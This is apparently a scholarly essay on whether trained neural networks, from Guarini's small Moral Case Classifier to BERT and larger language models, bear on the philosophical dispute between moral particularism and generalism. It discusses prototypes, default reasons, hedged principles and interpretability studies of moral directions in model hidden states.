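Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. To train a network, the programmer presents a case, compares the output with the correct label, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next case. Nobody formulates a principle at any step, and what the network learns is stored only in its weights. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, trained networks on moral cases and doubts that they support Dancy's view.

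Verdict directions have a closer connection to prototypes than one might expect. Let *m*₁ be the average hidden state of the texts about wrong acts and *m*₀ the average for the other texts. These are the prototypes. A new hidden state *h* is closer to *m*₁ than to *m*₀ exactly when

(*m*₁ − *m*₀) · *h* > (|*m*₁|² − |*m*₀|²) / 2

where |*m*| is the length of *m*. The left side is the reading along the difference-of-means direction, and the right side is a constant. So projecting a text onto this direction and comparing it with two prototypes are the same calculation. Somebody who believed, with Rosch, that people store moral categories as prototypes should not be at all surprised to find a direction like this in a model trained on what people write.

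It is less clear that prototypes help particularism answer the argument about patterns. In a later paper, *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (2020), Tsu considers the reply that prototypes are a pattern too, since an act is wrong if it has one central feature or another. He objects that two acts could each have such a feature though one is a far more typical wrong than the other, and that an "or" leaves no room for such degrees. He seems right about "or", but the inequality above is as finite and definite as a list of features, and it allows for degrees because a reading can exceed the threshold by a little or a lot. So if any formula counts as a pattern, prototypes are patterns too.

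A particularist could concede this and dispute where the pattern lies. On John McDowell's view, which Tsu adapts for this purpose, moral acts may have nothing in common except the response they draw from people who share a way of life. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his very aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as an act of filial piety. An outsider could watch several such dances and see what they have in common, yet have no idea why anyone would call them pious. A score along a verdict direction can likewise be understood as a record of how a system trained on human judgments responds to an act. Acts with high scores share that response, but it doesn't follow that the acts themselves have anything else in common.

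### Churchland on moral knowledge without rules

The philosopher Paul Churchland goes further and argues that moral knowledge consists of the weights in a network, which are the strengths of its connections. The main illustration in Churchland's *Rules* is a small network that recognises emotions in faces. Its bottom layer has 4,096 cells, which hold an image of a face. Each connects to all 80 cells in a middle layer, making 327,680 connections. Those 80 cells connect to five cells at the top, one for each emotion. Learning adjusts the weights until a smiling face activates the cell for happiness. Churchland thinks that the brain does the same with about 100 trillion connections, and that a person's moral character is the way those connections are set.

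The cell for happiness combines the activity of the 80 middle cells using one fixed set of weights, so this network has a direction for happiness. That doesn't mean there must be principles of happy faces, or that an open mouth always counts towards happiness. An open mouth can be part of a laugh or a scream, and the middle layer serves to distinguish them.

In Churchland's moral example, you are eight years old and in a classroom at lunchtime when you see Johnny quietly take a banana from the bag next to Michael. You see a theft and tell Johnny off at once. On Churchland's account, your brain has matched the scene to a prototype built up from earlier experience, and the prototype brings expectations with it, such as that Michael will be upset. If you then learn that Michael stole the banana first and Johnny was only taking it back, the scene fits a different prototype and you see Johnny's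 act quite differently, still without having consulted a rule.

Churchland supports this with evidence that moral competence survives without stated rules. Chimpanzees and wolves maintain a social order without any language for stating rules. A stroke left his relative Aunt Betty unable to produce or understand language, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He also cites a congressman who went on television to defend the public display of the Ten Commandments, calling them the foundation of morality, but could name only three of them.

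These cases are good evidence that people can reach moral verdicts without using principles as guides. Aunt Betty cannot have been reciting a rule about pastries to herself. The cases are much weaker evidence against principles as standards, because a principle could explain why equal shares were fair even if nobody at the table had ever put it into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism similarly points out that people can often just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, which is compatible with grammar being a system of rules.

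Tsu reports that Andy Clark, who shares Churchland's picture of the brain, agrees that networks do not work by applying strict moral rules, but thinks that rules summarising past judgments are essential when people with different outlooks must solve a problem together. Clark imagines Muslim parents who want their daughter excused from school activities that involve physical closeness to boys, and a head teacher who would rather let the girl decide. Neither side can give the other its network weights, so each has to state its principles. Tsu thinks that a story or a parable might serve as well, but most particularists already accept rules that summarise past judgments.

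### Harman on reasoning from case to case

Both sides could agree that people learn without formulating principles and still disagree about whether a verdict can be *reasonable* if no principle supports it. Gilbert Harman argued that it can, using statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how reliably one can classify new cases from old ones.

The usual method in that field uses labelled cases to choose a general rule, then applies the rule to each new case. Transduction, an alternative developed by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, goes from the labelled cases to the new ones while also taking account of which new cases have come up. Suppose that a single number measures how much pressure an offer puts on the person who receives it, and that people have judged an offer at 1 acceptable and an offer at 9 wrong. A rule that puts the cut-off halfway between them, at 5, makes an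 offer at 6 wrong. But suppose that offers at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 are also waiting for a judgment. The widest gap is now between 6 and 8, and if that is the natural place to draw the line, the offer at 6 is acceptable. If the other offers were at 2, 3, 7 and 8 instead, the widest gap would be between 3 and 6, and the same offer would be wrong.

Harman pointed out that transduction can be more accurate than inferring a general rule and then applying it. If so, it can be reasonable to accept a verdict about a particular act without first accepting an exceptionless principle that covers it. Harman and Kulkarni say that this provides a possible account of a certain sort of particularism, and that it might explain some experiments in which people seem inconsistent, since someone who reasons this way may judge the same case differently depending on which other cases they are considering. Whether people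 do reason this way is a hard empirical question.

This helps particularists with the question of justification, but it doesn't describe a verdict direction. A researcher fits a probe once and applies it unchanged to every new text, regardless of what other texts there are. In statistical learning theory, a probe is a rule, and fitting a rule before applying it is the two-step method that transduction replaces.

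However, the theory uses "rule" for any way of dividing the possible cases into yes and no, even by tossing a coin for each one. The rules that generalists and particularists argue about have to explain something. Someone who says that a network "follows a rule" could mean either kind.

### Berker's argument and the trained network

Many particularists say that people can manage without principles. As Berker reads them, they also deny that the combinatorial function, which leads from reasons to the verdict, has any finite expression. A trained network is a finite list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, so if one could get moral verdicts right, it would seem to be the kind of finite expression they say is impossible.

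Berker argues that this denial, combined with holism, leaves particularists with no clear idea of a reason, by going through possible definitions of one. If a reason against lying were something that would make a lie wrong if nothing else mattered, lying would count against an act in every case, which holism denies. On another definition, a reason for an act is something whose removal would make the act less right. Dancy himself has a counterexample, in which friendship is part of what makes it good to do something for a friend, yet it might have been better still to do it for someone who was not a friend.

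That leaves the idea that a reason contributes towards an act's being right. Berker tests it by writing *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the weights of two reasons, positive for reasons in favour and negative for reasons against, and trying out different totals:

- *r*₁ + *r*₂ works, because a reason in favour always raises the total.
- *r*₁³ + *r*₂ also works, because cubing a number keeps its sign.
- *r*₁² + *r*₂ does not. A reason against with a weight of −2 would add 4 to the total, and so count in favour.
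- *r*₁ × *r*₂ does not either, because the effect of one reason depends on the sign of the other.

Talk of "counting in favour" makes sense only if the function resembles the first two, and most functions don't. Berker asks how particularists could know that the true function is one of the exceptions if they also think nobody could write it down.

A network provides an answer to part of this complaint. In the pleasure example, Tyler's pleasure counts against the act in the sense that changing *x*₁ from 1 to 0, with *x*₂ held fixed, raises the score from −1 to 0. A particularist could use this test to give polarity a definite sense even when it varies from case to case. (Dancy's friendship case would still cause trouble, since by the same test the friendship would count against helping.) But the test needs a formula, so a particularist who relies on it can no longer deny that one exists, and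 Berker holds that conceding this brings exceptionless principles with it.

Berker's other suggested solution is to stop talking about individual reasons. There would be only non-moral facts and verdicts, connected by the situation as a whole. This closely resembles a network that has a verdict direction but no separate contributory directions. However, someone who takes this view cannot use the usual argument for particularism, which starts from the way individual reasons change polarity.

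### Why matching verdicts is not enough

Suppose, then, that a network gave the right verdict on every description anyone showed it. Would that refute particularism?

The network isn't the combinatorial function, because its inputs are words and not reasons, but pointing this out does little to show that the network is compatible with particularism. Berker distinguishes three kinds of principle: those that lead from facts to reasons, from reasons to verdicts, and directly from facts to verdicts. The particularists he has in mind reject all three, and a network that takes descriptions and returns verdicts would be a candidate for the third kind.

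A better reply is that "every description anyone showed it" covers far less than every possible case. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input, so it can read only finitely many texts. Any function on a finite set has a finite expression, even if it is just an enormous table listing each text with its verdict. So even a perfect record would not show that all of morality, which covers an unlimited range of possible situations, has a finite expression. Particularists have also always accepted that people, whose brains are finite networks, can judge well. Some describe moral wisdom as a skill that applies widely but can fail in circumstances unlike any the person has met, and they could say the same of a machine.

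The main reply is that matching every verdict isn't enough to make a function a moral principle, whatever the function's size. Supervenience guarantees a function that takes the complete non-moral description of an act and its world and returns the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all sides generally agree this "supervenience function" is not a moral principle. It includes irrelevant detail, is a vast list of alternatives joined by "or", and doesn't explain why anything is right or wrong. If matching every verdict were enough, supervenience alone would make particularism false.

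The same objections apply to a large trained network, though not with equal force. A model's weights certainly encode a great deal that has nothing to do with ethics, such as spelling and the tone people tend to use when describing crimes. They are also not an explanation that a person could recognise as one. If a friend asked why it was wrong to read her diary, listing eight billion weights would not answer her, even if the model computed from them always produced the word "wrong".

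A network, however, gets new cases right by using weights it learned from old ones, whereas a supervenience function covers a new case only because it already contains an entry for it. The argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore still applies, because a network can do this only if the old and new cases share some regularity. The comparison with supervenience shows only that a regularity need not be a principle, since a principle must also identify the features that make acts right or wrong.

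So a trained network wouldn't refute particularists who deny that morality depends on explanatory principles. A perfect one would count against those who deny that morality's verdicts can be finitely expressed, at least over the cases that people could ever describe. Particularists also cannot assume that what lies behind a verdict direction will always be too complex to state. The two units in the pleasure network turned out to be a short principle once someone named them. To learn whether the same could happen with a real model, researchers would have to examine the layers that lead up to the verdict, because the direction alone doesn't show how the verdict was reached.

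## The case for principles that allow polarity to change

The short rule that summed up the pleasure network is a principle, but it lets pleasure change polarity, which atomism rules out. Many generalists now defend a view of this kind. They accept Dancy's claim that reasons depend on context and add that this dependence follows rules.

### Holism without particularism

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism gives particularism no support. Holism is the view that a reason could behave differently in another case, which leaves open whether anyone could state in advance when it will. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism uses Kant as an example. On their reading, Kant thought that advancing someone's happiness counts in an act's favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing.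 A thief's enjoyment of the money would then be no reason at all to steal it, rather than a reason that others outweigh. So Kant, who firmly believed in principles, was arguably a holist about happiness.

Happiness only drops out in Kant's case. For a full reversal, Richard Holton offers compost, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). The worms in a compost heap die if it becomes too acid or too alkaline. Adding something alkaline is therefore good for an acid heap and bad for an alkaline one. Yet the rule is simple. If we suppose that worms do best at a pH of 7, a rough version would be

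benefit = (7 − pH of the heap) × alkalinity of the material

which is positive for a heap at 6 and negative for a heap at 8. The principle just has to mention the heap as well as the material. Holton concludes that particularists need a further premise, that the relevant considerations are infinitely many.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Schroeder (2007) argues that, for any feature, a principle need only sort the possible cases into those where the feature is a reason for the act, those where it is a reason against it, and those where it is neither. If cases fall into more than one group, the feature behaves as holists claim, and the sorting can still hold without exception.

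Schroeder thinks this is too obvious to have been the point in dispute. He suggests that Dancy's real target is the assumption that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason intrinsically, meaning in all circumstances. Ross thought keeping a promise was an intrinsic reason of this kind. Holism is a good argument against the assumption, but a theory can be general without making it. For example, some divine command theorists say that everything wrong is wrong because God forbids it. On their view, nothing is intrinsically wrong, not even disobeying God, but one explanation still covers every case.

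### Cosmic accidents

Dancy has admitted that he was sometimes "rash enough" to claim that holism makes principles impossible. His more careful reply is that holism would make any true principles "cosmic accidents". Suppose everyone who ever lived on a certain street happened to own an even number of spoons. That generalisation would be true, but nobody would study the street to find a law that explains it. If true moral principles are also coincidences, then moral philosophers have spent centuries looking for generalisations of this kind.

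McKeever and Ridge answer that whether a principle is an accident depends on what moral properties are, not on whether the principle allows for holism. Suppose being good is simply being non-malicious pleasure. Then pleasure is good only when it is non-malicious, and that rule is no more a coincidence than the presence of hydrogen in water. The compost rule is no accident either, because the needs of worms explain it.

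This shows that principles with exceptions *need* not be accidents. To show that they in fact are not accidents, someone would have to defend an account of what goodness or wrongness is. Dancy accepts no account of the required kind, and few philosophers would accept the one in the example.

McKeever and Ridge also argue from moral knowledge. A wise person can judge a wide range of unfamiliar cases correctly. They think this would be impossible unless only a limited number of considerations could be reasons, and only a limited number of enablers and disablers could affect them, in regular ways. Otherwise the wise person would never finish checking. Schroeder is not persuaded, because McKeever and Ridge themselves allow that anything can be evidence for anything and that just about anything can undermine that evidence, yet people still know things. It isn't clear why this open-endedness should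 stop you from knowing that Tom was wrong to steal the library book if it doesn't stop you from knowing that he stole it.

### Four ways to write in the exceptions

Anyone who defends principles of this kind has to say what form the principles take. Listing exceptions one at a time is unpromising, since "killing is wrong except in self-defence" soon needs a second exception and then a third. Four proposals are meant to allow exceptions without listing them all.

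Pekka Väyrynen defends hedged principles, which include a condition such as "other things equal". The condition may specify what must hold for a feature such as lying to count morally, or it may require only that nothing prevents the feature from counting. The hedge risks making the principle empty, so that "lying is wrong, other things equal" means only "lying is wrong except when it isn't".

Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, also argues that such principles should not be read as claims about how often a feature counts. In a country where officials extort most promises, most promises would give no reason to keep them. But the principle that a promise gives a reason to keep it unless someone extorted it would still be true there. How often exceptions arise depends on what the world happens to be like, which a theory of reasons shouldn't try to settle. Similarly, if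 deception raises a language model's wrongness score in 95% of a researcher's texts, that figure partly reflects which texts the researcher chose. It doesn't show whether a rule separates those texts from the other 5%.

Holton starts from a fact about logic. Adding a premise to a valid deductive argument never makes it invalid. If "this is a killing" and "all killings are wrong" together prove that an act is wrong, they still prove it after you learn that the killing was in self-defence. So if new facts can overturn a moral conclusion, it seems that no valid argument supported it in the first place. Holton fixes this with an extra clause:

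1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the ones in the argument. One principle supersedes another if it describes the act more specifically and implies an incompatible verdict, as "a killing in self-defence is permissible" does here. If the killing was in self-defence, the argument is still valid, but its third premise is false.

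The philosopher Timothy Williamson worried that this makes every principle true, even "if something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it". Only a killing for which "that's it" holds could show this principle to be false. But anyone can supersede the principle by adding an idle detail: "if something is a killing and grass is green, you shouldn't do it". The "if" part of the bad principle is then never satisfied, and logicians count such a conditional as true. Holton replies that a moral principle may not contain idle details, though he concedes that he hasn't worked out exactly how to state this rule.

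Holton's principled particularism holds that no finite set of principles covers every case, and he compares this to arithmetic. Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, but nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or that children can't learn it. Holton's principles are better for justifying a verdict than for finding one, because nobody can be certain that the third premise is true.

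Mark Lance and Margaret Little compare "lying is wrong" to "tigers have stripes", which is true although some tigers have none. On their account, "lying is wrong" means that lying is wrong in privileged or normal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this allows for a kind of exception that Holton's clause does not. If a murderer at the door asks where your friend is, another moral principle supersedes the one about lying. In a game where deception is part of the fun, the rule against lying no longer has a point, so no other principle needs to supersede it. Ravi Thakral has since argued that moral principles are generalisations of this type, some of which allow far more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" allows a great many and "mosquitoes have wings" far fewer. "In chess, bishops move diagonally" allows none, and Thakral thinks the same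 may be true of "torturing babies for fun is wrong".

The most exact proposal, John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), uses default logic, a branch of logic for conclusions that further information can overturn. A default is a rule that leads from a fact to a conclusion unless something blocks it. Some defaults take priority over others, and a default can also exclude another from consideration. A fact is a reason when it triggers a default that nothing has excluded. Here is a small theory of this kind about whether to say something untrue. It uses the board game Diplomacy, in which players lie to each other about their alliances. Schroeder mentions the game as a case where lying may not count against an act.

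- d1: it is a lie → don't say it
- d2: it would save a life → say it
- d3: it is a move in a game of Diplomacy → exclude d1
- d4: it would cheat another player out of real money → exclude d3
- d2 has priority over d1

| Facts | Defaults in play | Is the lie a reason against? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | d1 | Yes | Don't say it |
| A lie that would save a life | d1, d2 | Yes, but outweighed | Say it |
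| A lie in Diplomacy | d3 | No | Nothing against saying it |
| A lie in Diplomacy, for real money | d1, d4 | Yes | Don't say it |

The second and third rows show the difference between outweighing and disabling. In the second, d1 still applies but d2 outweighs it, while in the third d1 no longer applies. In the fourth, one fact disables the disabler, so the lie counts against the act again. Four fixed rules and one priority produce all of these results, so the behaviour is both holistic and entirely predictable.

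No lie in the table counts in *favour* of saying something. To get a reversal, one could add a fifth default, from "it is a lie and a move in Diplomacy" to "say it", since good lies make the game more fun. An atomist could then reply, as before, that this combination was the real reason. Default logic can represent the change in the verdict exactly, but it doesn't determine which fact should be called the "reason".

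### The flattening objection

A principle names the features that matter. Particularists have no principles to do this, so they have sometimes said that any feature can matter, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week", as Little put it. A utilitarian could agree that shoelace colour can matter indirectly, since the wrong colour might make people miserable. But McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, take particularists to mean that shoelace colour could be a reason in its own right. They object that this flattens the moral landscape by putting shoelace colour on the same level as pain.

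Dancy answers that some reasons "arrive switched on". He calls pain a default reason because it counts against an act without needing an enabler to switch it on, though something can still switch it off. Shoelace colour counts for nothing without an enabler.

McKeever and Ridge reply that every reason needs at least one enabler, since nothing can be a reason for you to do what you cannot do. This is easy to fix by setting aside the enablers that all reasons share and saying that a default reason needs no *further* ones. Their second objection is stronger. Suppose that pleasure is a reason unless it is sadistic. We could call pleasure a default reason that sadism disables, or a non-default reason that the absence of sadism enables. These seem to be two descriptions of the same facts. If so, whether a reason counts as default depends only on how someone chooses to describe it, and can't mark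 a deep difference between pain and shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge allow that the label "default" might still have a practical use, but then it may reflect only our local circumstances.

Some particularists accept the conclusion, as Alan Thomas did when he replied, "The normative landscape is flat." *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (Hicks 2014) argues that they don't have to. Holism is a claim only about features that are reasons in some case. Hicks's particularist also holds that an exact statement of when a feature counts would have to mention infinitely many facts, but an infinite list can still leave things out, as the list of even numbers leaves out 7. So a particularist can agree with the utilitarian that shoelace colour matters only through its effects on other things.

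Hicks seems to be right, so the objection works against what Little and Dancy wrote but not against particularism itself. Still, if there are principles, they explain the gap between pain and shoelaces, whereas Hicks's particularist can accept the gap but needs another explanation for it.

### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Marcello Guarini questioned Dancy's suggestion about neural networks in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. In a later paper, published in 2013, Guarini examined the inside of a network trained on moral cases, called the Moral Case Classifier. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit, plus 24 context units that serve as a memory by storing a copy of the hidden units' previous values.

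The network receives each case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", then a motive or a consequence. Each phrase is a fixed pattern of numbers on the input units. The phrases cover two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the output to be 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, using 59 cases, and kept 267 others for testing. Training went much better when the network had to classify each case as it unfolded, and some versions could not learn at all when they gave a verdict only at the end.

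After training, the hidden units represent each case as 24 numbers, or a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini applied principal component analysis to these points, which finds the direction in which they vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. This result alone is unsurprising, because the network's last layer is linear.

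Killing, acting out of revenge and making many innocents suffer generally moved a case towards the impermissible end of this line. Self-defence, relieving extreme suffering and gaining freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end. Other components also reflected some of these features. Among the permissible cases, those that involved freedom from a burden or saved many innocent lives scored high on the fifth component, and those that did both scored higher still.

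The burden cases come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article on abortion. In her example, you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The network classified all 74 cases this way, 37 of each kind across training and testing.

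Guarini then tested the two features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" alone as impermissible. It classified the case as permissible when a meaningless pattern replaced the verb and "freedom from imposed burden results" followed. So the two features seem to have opposite effects on the output, with killing outweighing freedom from imposed burden when both are present.

### Strong and weak standards

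Guarini describes what the network learned in terms of contributory standards, or principles about contributory reasons. A strong standard fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act and by how much, as the additive model does, while a weak standard fixes only whether it counts for or against. Under a weak standard, killing might always count against an act, but more when the killer planned it and less in self-defence.

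Guarini thinks the network needs the weak kind. The output unit classified a case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but the case's representation in the hidden units was closer to those of the permissible cases. Guarini infers that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer and that the reverse is true at the output, so how much each feature counts changes while its direction stays the same.

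This relies heavily on a single measure of closeness. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cluster in units of the cluster's spread. If a point is 6 units from the centres of two clusters with spreads of 2 and 4, it is 3 spreads from the first but only 1.5 from the second. So the case may look closer to the permissible acts merely because those acts are more varied. Guarini accepts that other measures might give different results.

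The argument against treating cases as indivisible wholes is stronger. A holist could say that killing-to-escape-a-burden counts against an act as a single unit, even if killing and freedom each make their own contribution when they occur apart. Guarini replies that this leaves the layout of the hidden space unexplained. Adding killing to a case reliably shifts its position in that space one way and adding freedom shifts it the other way, which makes sense if the parts contribute separately. A learner that treated every case as an indivisible whole would also be just a lookup table, with no basis for comparing a new case with old ones.

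Few particularists believe in indivisible wholes, however. Dancy holds that features have default polarities that context can reverse, and Guarini's argument against this relies on an example rather than the network. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, with other people trapped behind him. In the first version they must kill him to escape, in the second they must wound him gravely, and in the third they only have to ask him to make an effort. If the need to save everyone disabled the badness of killing, nothing would count against the first act or the third, so the two should seem morally alike. In fact the first is much more like the second. Guarini concludes that killing still counts against the act in the first version. This argument is persuasive about killing, but it doesn't extend to pleasure or jokes, where the case for reversal is stronger.

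The network is quite limited. It has 57 units, and its inputs are ready-made phrases. It could not detect what a rape and an enslavement have in common unless someone added "violates autonomy" to both descriptions and retrained it. More importantly for the dispute over principles, Guarini chose the cases and their labels. A network trained on verdicts in which killing always counts against an act will tend to reproduce that pattern. If the training cases had included cruel pleasures, the network could presumably have learned a reversal of polarity, since even two hidden units can represent one. The experiment shows that someone can find contributory standards in a network that was given no moral rules. It does not show whether morality itself contains such standards, and Guarini warns that the findings may not hold for more complex systems.

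### What this view predicts of a language model

If reasons change with context by rule, the effect of one feature on a verdict can be written as

contribution = *g*(context) · *x*

where *x* is how strongly the feature is present and *g* is a gate, a number that depends on the rest of the situation. In a language model, *x* would be the reading along a contributory direction, such as the one for deception. The contribution would be the amount by which deception moves the reading along the verdict direction.

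The views discussed so far differ in how *g* can vary with context. In the additive model, *g* is the same number in every context. Under a weak contributory standard, it can vary in size but not in sign. A disabler sets it to zero, and a reversal changes its sign. Several earlier examples involve reversals. In the compost rule, *g* is 7 minus the pH of the heap. In the pleasure network, *g* = 1 − 2*x*₂, which is 1 for a harmless event and −1 for someone's suffering.

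Without a restriction on *g*, the formula rules nothing out. When *x* is 1, the contribution equals *g*, which could take a different value for every text, so particularists could accept the formula. The middle position adds that *g* depends on a limited set of conditions. Guarini calls a suitable set "surveyable", meaning short enough for a person to use as a premise in reasoning.

A researcher could test this restriction. Suppose that three yes-or-no conditions control how much deception matters: whether everyone knows it is a game, whether the deceived person consented, and whether that person is trying to hurt someone. These conditions can combine in eight ways. If each condition shifts *g* by a fixed amount, four numbers describe the whole gate, one for the starting value and one for each condition. The researcher could estimate these numbers from four well-chosen combinations, predict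 *g* for the other four combinations, and check the predictions on stories about quite different subjects. The view allows a few extra terms for conditions that interact. It would count against the view if each new batch of stories kept requiring new conditions, with no sign of the list ending.

The formula also separates how a model represents a feature from how it uses that feature. A model could represent deception along the same direction in every text while its later layers used that information differently from one text to the next. The reading for deception would then be as high for a bluff at poker as for a fraud, but only the fraud would get a high wrongness score. So a contributory direction that works in every context is not evidence of atomism, because it shows that *x* is stable, while atomism is a claim about *g*.

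The formula does not capture one part of the philosophers' dispute, because a gate that closes for sadistic pleasure is the same function as a gate that opens for non-sadistic pleasure. McKeever and Ridge's objection to default reasons would lead one to expect this. But texts often leave the conditions out. If the input is only "She deceived him", the model has no information about games or consent, so a researcher could measure *g* for that sentence and treat the value as the model's default.

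Finally, a model's gates might be regular even if nobody could survey them all. Guarini imagines a mathematical analysis showing that certain features tend strongly to count in one direction, and that nobody could master the space of cases without these tendencies, although the conditions on them are too numerous to list in ordinary language. Guarini would count the regularity in favor of generalists and the impossibility of stating it in favor of particularists. Nothing suggests that the 57-unit network is like this, but a language model with billions of weights could be.

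## What the moral directions found in language models encode

To test whether considerations change polarity inside a model, a researcher needs one direction for the verdict and another for a feature such as deception. Researchers have reported several "moral directions", but these may track different things: whether an act is wrong, whether one morally relevant feature is present, whether a text is about morality at all, or whether something is good or bad in any way, moral or not. The charge of generalism concerns directions that track wrongness, so it matters whether anyone has found one.

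### The "moral direction" of BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported the first moral direction in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They studied BERT, which Google released in 2018. They put actions such as stealing, lying, loving and helping into several differently worded questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged BERT's vectors for each action's questions. They then used principal component analysis, which Guarini had used on a much smaller network, to find the line along which these averages varied most. Things people should do lay towards one end and things they shouldn't do towards the other, so the researchers called this line the moral direction. It accounted for about 26% of the variation. Any phrase gets a score from its position along the line, with "kill people"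 set at −1.

They also asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about bare actions, such as "kill", and the same actions in context, such as "kill time". Context changed the students' answers significantly, and BERT's scores for the phrases correlated with those answers. This shows that the direction reflects the whole phrase and not just its verb. It doesn't show that the direction copes with changes of polarity, because killing time isn't a kind of killing, so no consideration has changed sides. Owning a gun is a better test, because the gun is present in every context. BERT gave it a negative score in every context, whereas people's opinions varied, even about "having a gun to defend myself".

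These results fit the idea that the direction tracks moral verdicts, but the direction could equally well track good and bad in general. The researchers chose actions that ranged from very positive to very negative, so the largest difference among them was probably something like good versus bad. Loving someone, for example, is pleasant as well as right. To find out whether the direction is specifically moral, the researchers would have needed examples that are good or bad without being right or wrong. This hardly mattered for their practical purpose, because they used the score to guide another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text, and a general measure of good and bad may be enough for that.

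### What a contrast leaves in

Most later studies build a direction by contrasting two sets of texts, and the choice of sets largely determines what the direction tracks. Suppose, to simplify, that being about a moral matter shifts a text's hidden state by a vector *t*, and that describing something wrong shifts it by a further vector *w*. Then

mean(wrong acts) − mean(neutral texts) = *t* + *w*

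mean(wrong acts) − mean(right acts) = *w*

If instead the two sets describe different kinds of wrong, with topic vectors *t*₁ and *t*₂, the wrongness cancels:

mean(wrongs of kind 1) − mean(wrongs of kind 2) = (*t*₁ + *w*) − (*t*₂ + *w*) = *t*₁ − *t*₂

A researcher could call all three results a moral direction, but only *w* is a verdict direction, and even *w* might track badness in general.

### Directions for kinds of moral concern

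Two of the studies start from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory on which moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses about 200 short scenarios for each concern and about 200 more that describe breaches of social convention. The researchers used a language model to expand an existing set of scenarios and had people check the results. In each of 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they averaged the hidden states for one concern and subtracted the average for the breaches of convention. Both sets of scenarios describe violations, so the subtraction should remove much of what violations have in common and leave a direction for the kind of concern at stake. The researchers describe these directions as encoding a concern's "presence" relative to a non-moral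 baseline.

In all seven base models (models not yet trained to be chatbots), each of the five directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with its concern from baseline posts, but only modestly. Even at the layer where the separation was clearest, a post about authority scored higher than a baseline post about 61% of the time in a typical model, and a post about loyalty 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, baseline posts scored higher than labelled ones at about a third of the layers.

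The five concerns also gave fewer than five clearly separate directions. The directions for loyalty and authority were nearly the same in all 14 models, while the direction for sanctity was well separated from the rest in 12. This is still evidence against the view that models reduce every moral matter to harm, but it only partly supports a theory with five independent concerns.

The researchers also looked at a finer scale using sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some of the features close to the care direction responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. These look more like the considerations philosophers argue about than "care" does, since a scenario can raise the issue of care without anyone suffering.

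The researchers also steered the models while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the direction for a concern raised the model's score on it and subtracting the direction lowered the score, nearly in proportion to the steering strength. They had searched every layer for the one with the strongest roughly proportional response. Within the range they used, steering never lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. But the questionnaire measures how much a respondent cares about concerns such as loyalty, not how the respondent judges particular acts, so the results don't show whether a model with a stronger reading for loyalty would be more likely to condemn a given act or to approve of it.

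*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* instead trains a probe for each of six moral concerns (the usual five and liberty) to tell sentences about that concern from matched neutral sentences. This mixes the concern with whatever else moral sentences have in common, and a probe can do this without distinguishing right from wrong.

The main question was how the six directions relate to one another. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would be near 1 if all six directions were a single detector for moral content, and near 0 if they were unrelated detectors. The average cosine between them was about 0.26 in the middle and later layers. For six probes built in the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, the average was 0.013. If each moral direction is a common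 part plus a part of its own, at right angles to the common part and to the other directions' own parts, then the cosine between any two directions is the fraction of each direction's squared length that lies in the common part, which is about a quarter.

The shared quarter might mark a text as moral, or only as emotionally charged, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty usually are. The non-moral probes don't distinguish between these possibilities, because none of them compared emotional sentences with matched neutral ones.

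The earlier evidence from this study that models do not simply add up the two concerns in a dilemma now looks weaker. The sentences about single concerns were plain statements, while the dilemmas were very short stories, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The paper attributes much of the gap between the directions for dilemmas and those for single concerns to this difference in style.

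Style also affected the scores. On the dilemmas, a moral text still scored higher than its neutral twin more than 90% of the time. But the cut-offs fitted on plain statements often failed on stories, and for authority and loyalty they did little better than chance. The ranking within matched pairs therefore carried over to a new kind of writing, but the meaning of a given score did not, so these results don't support applying one threshold to every text.

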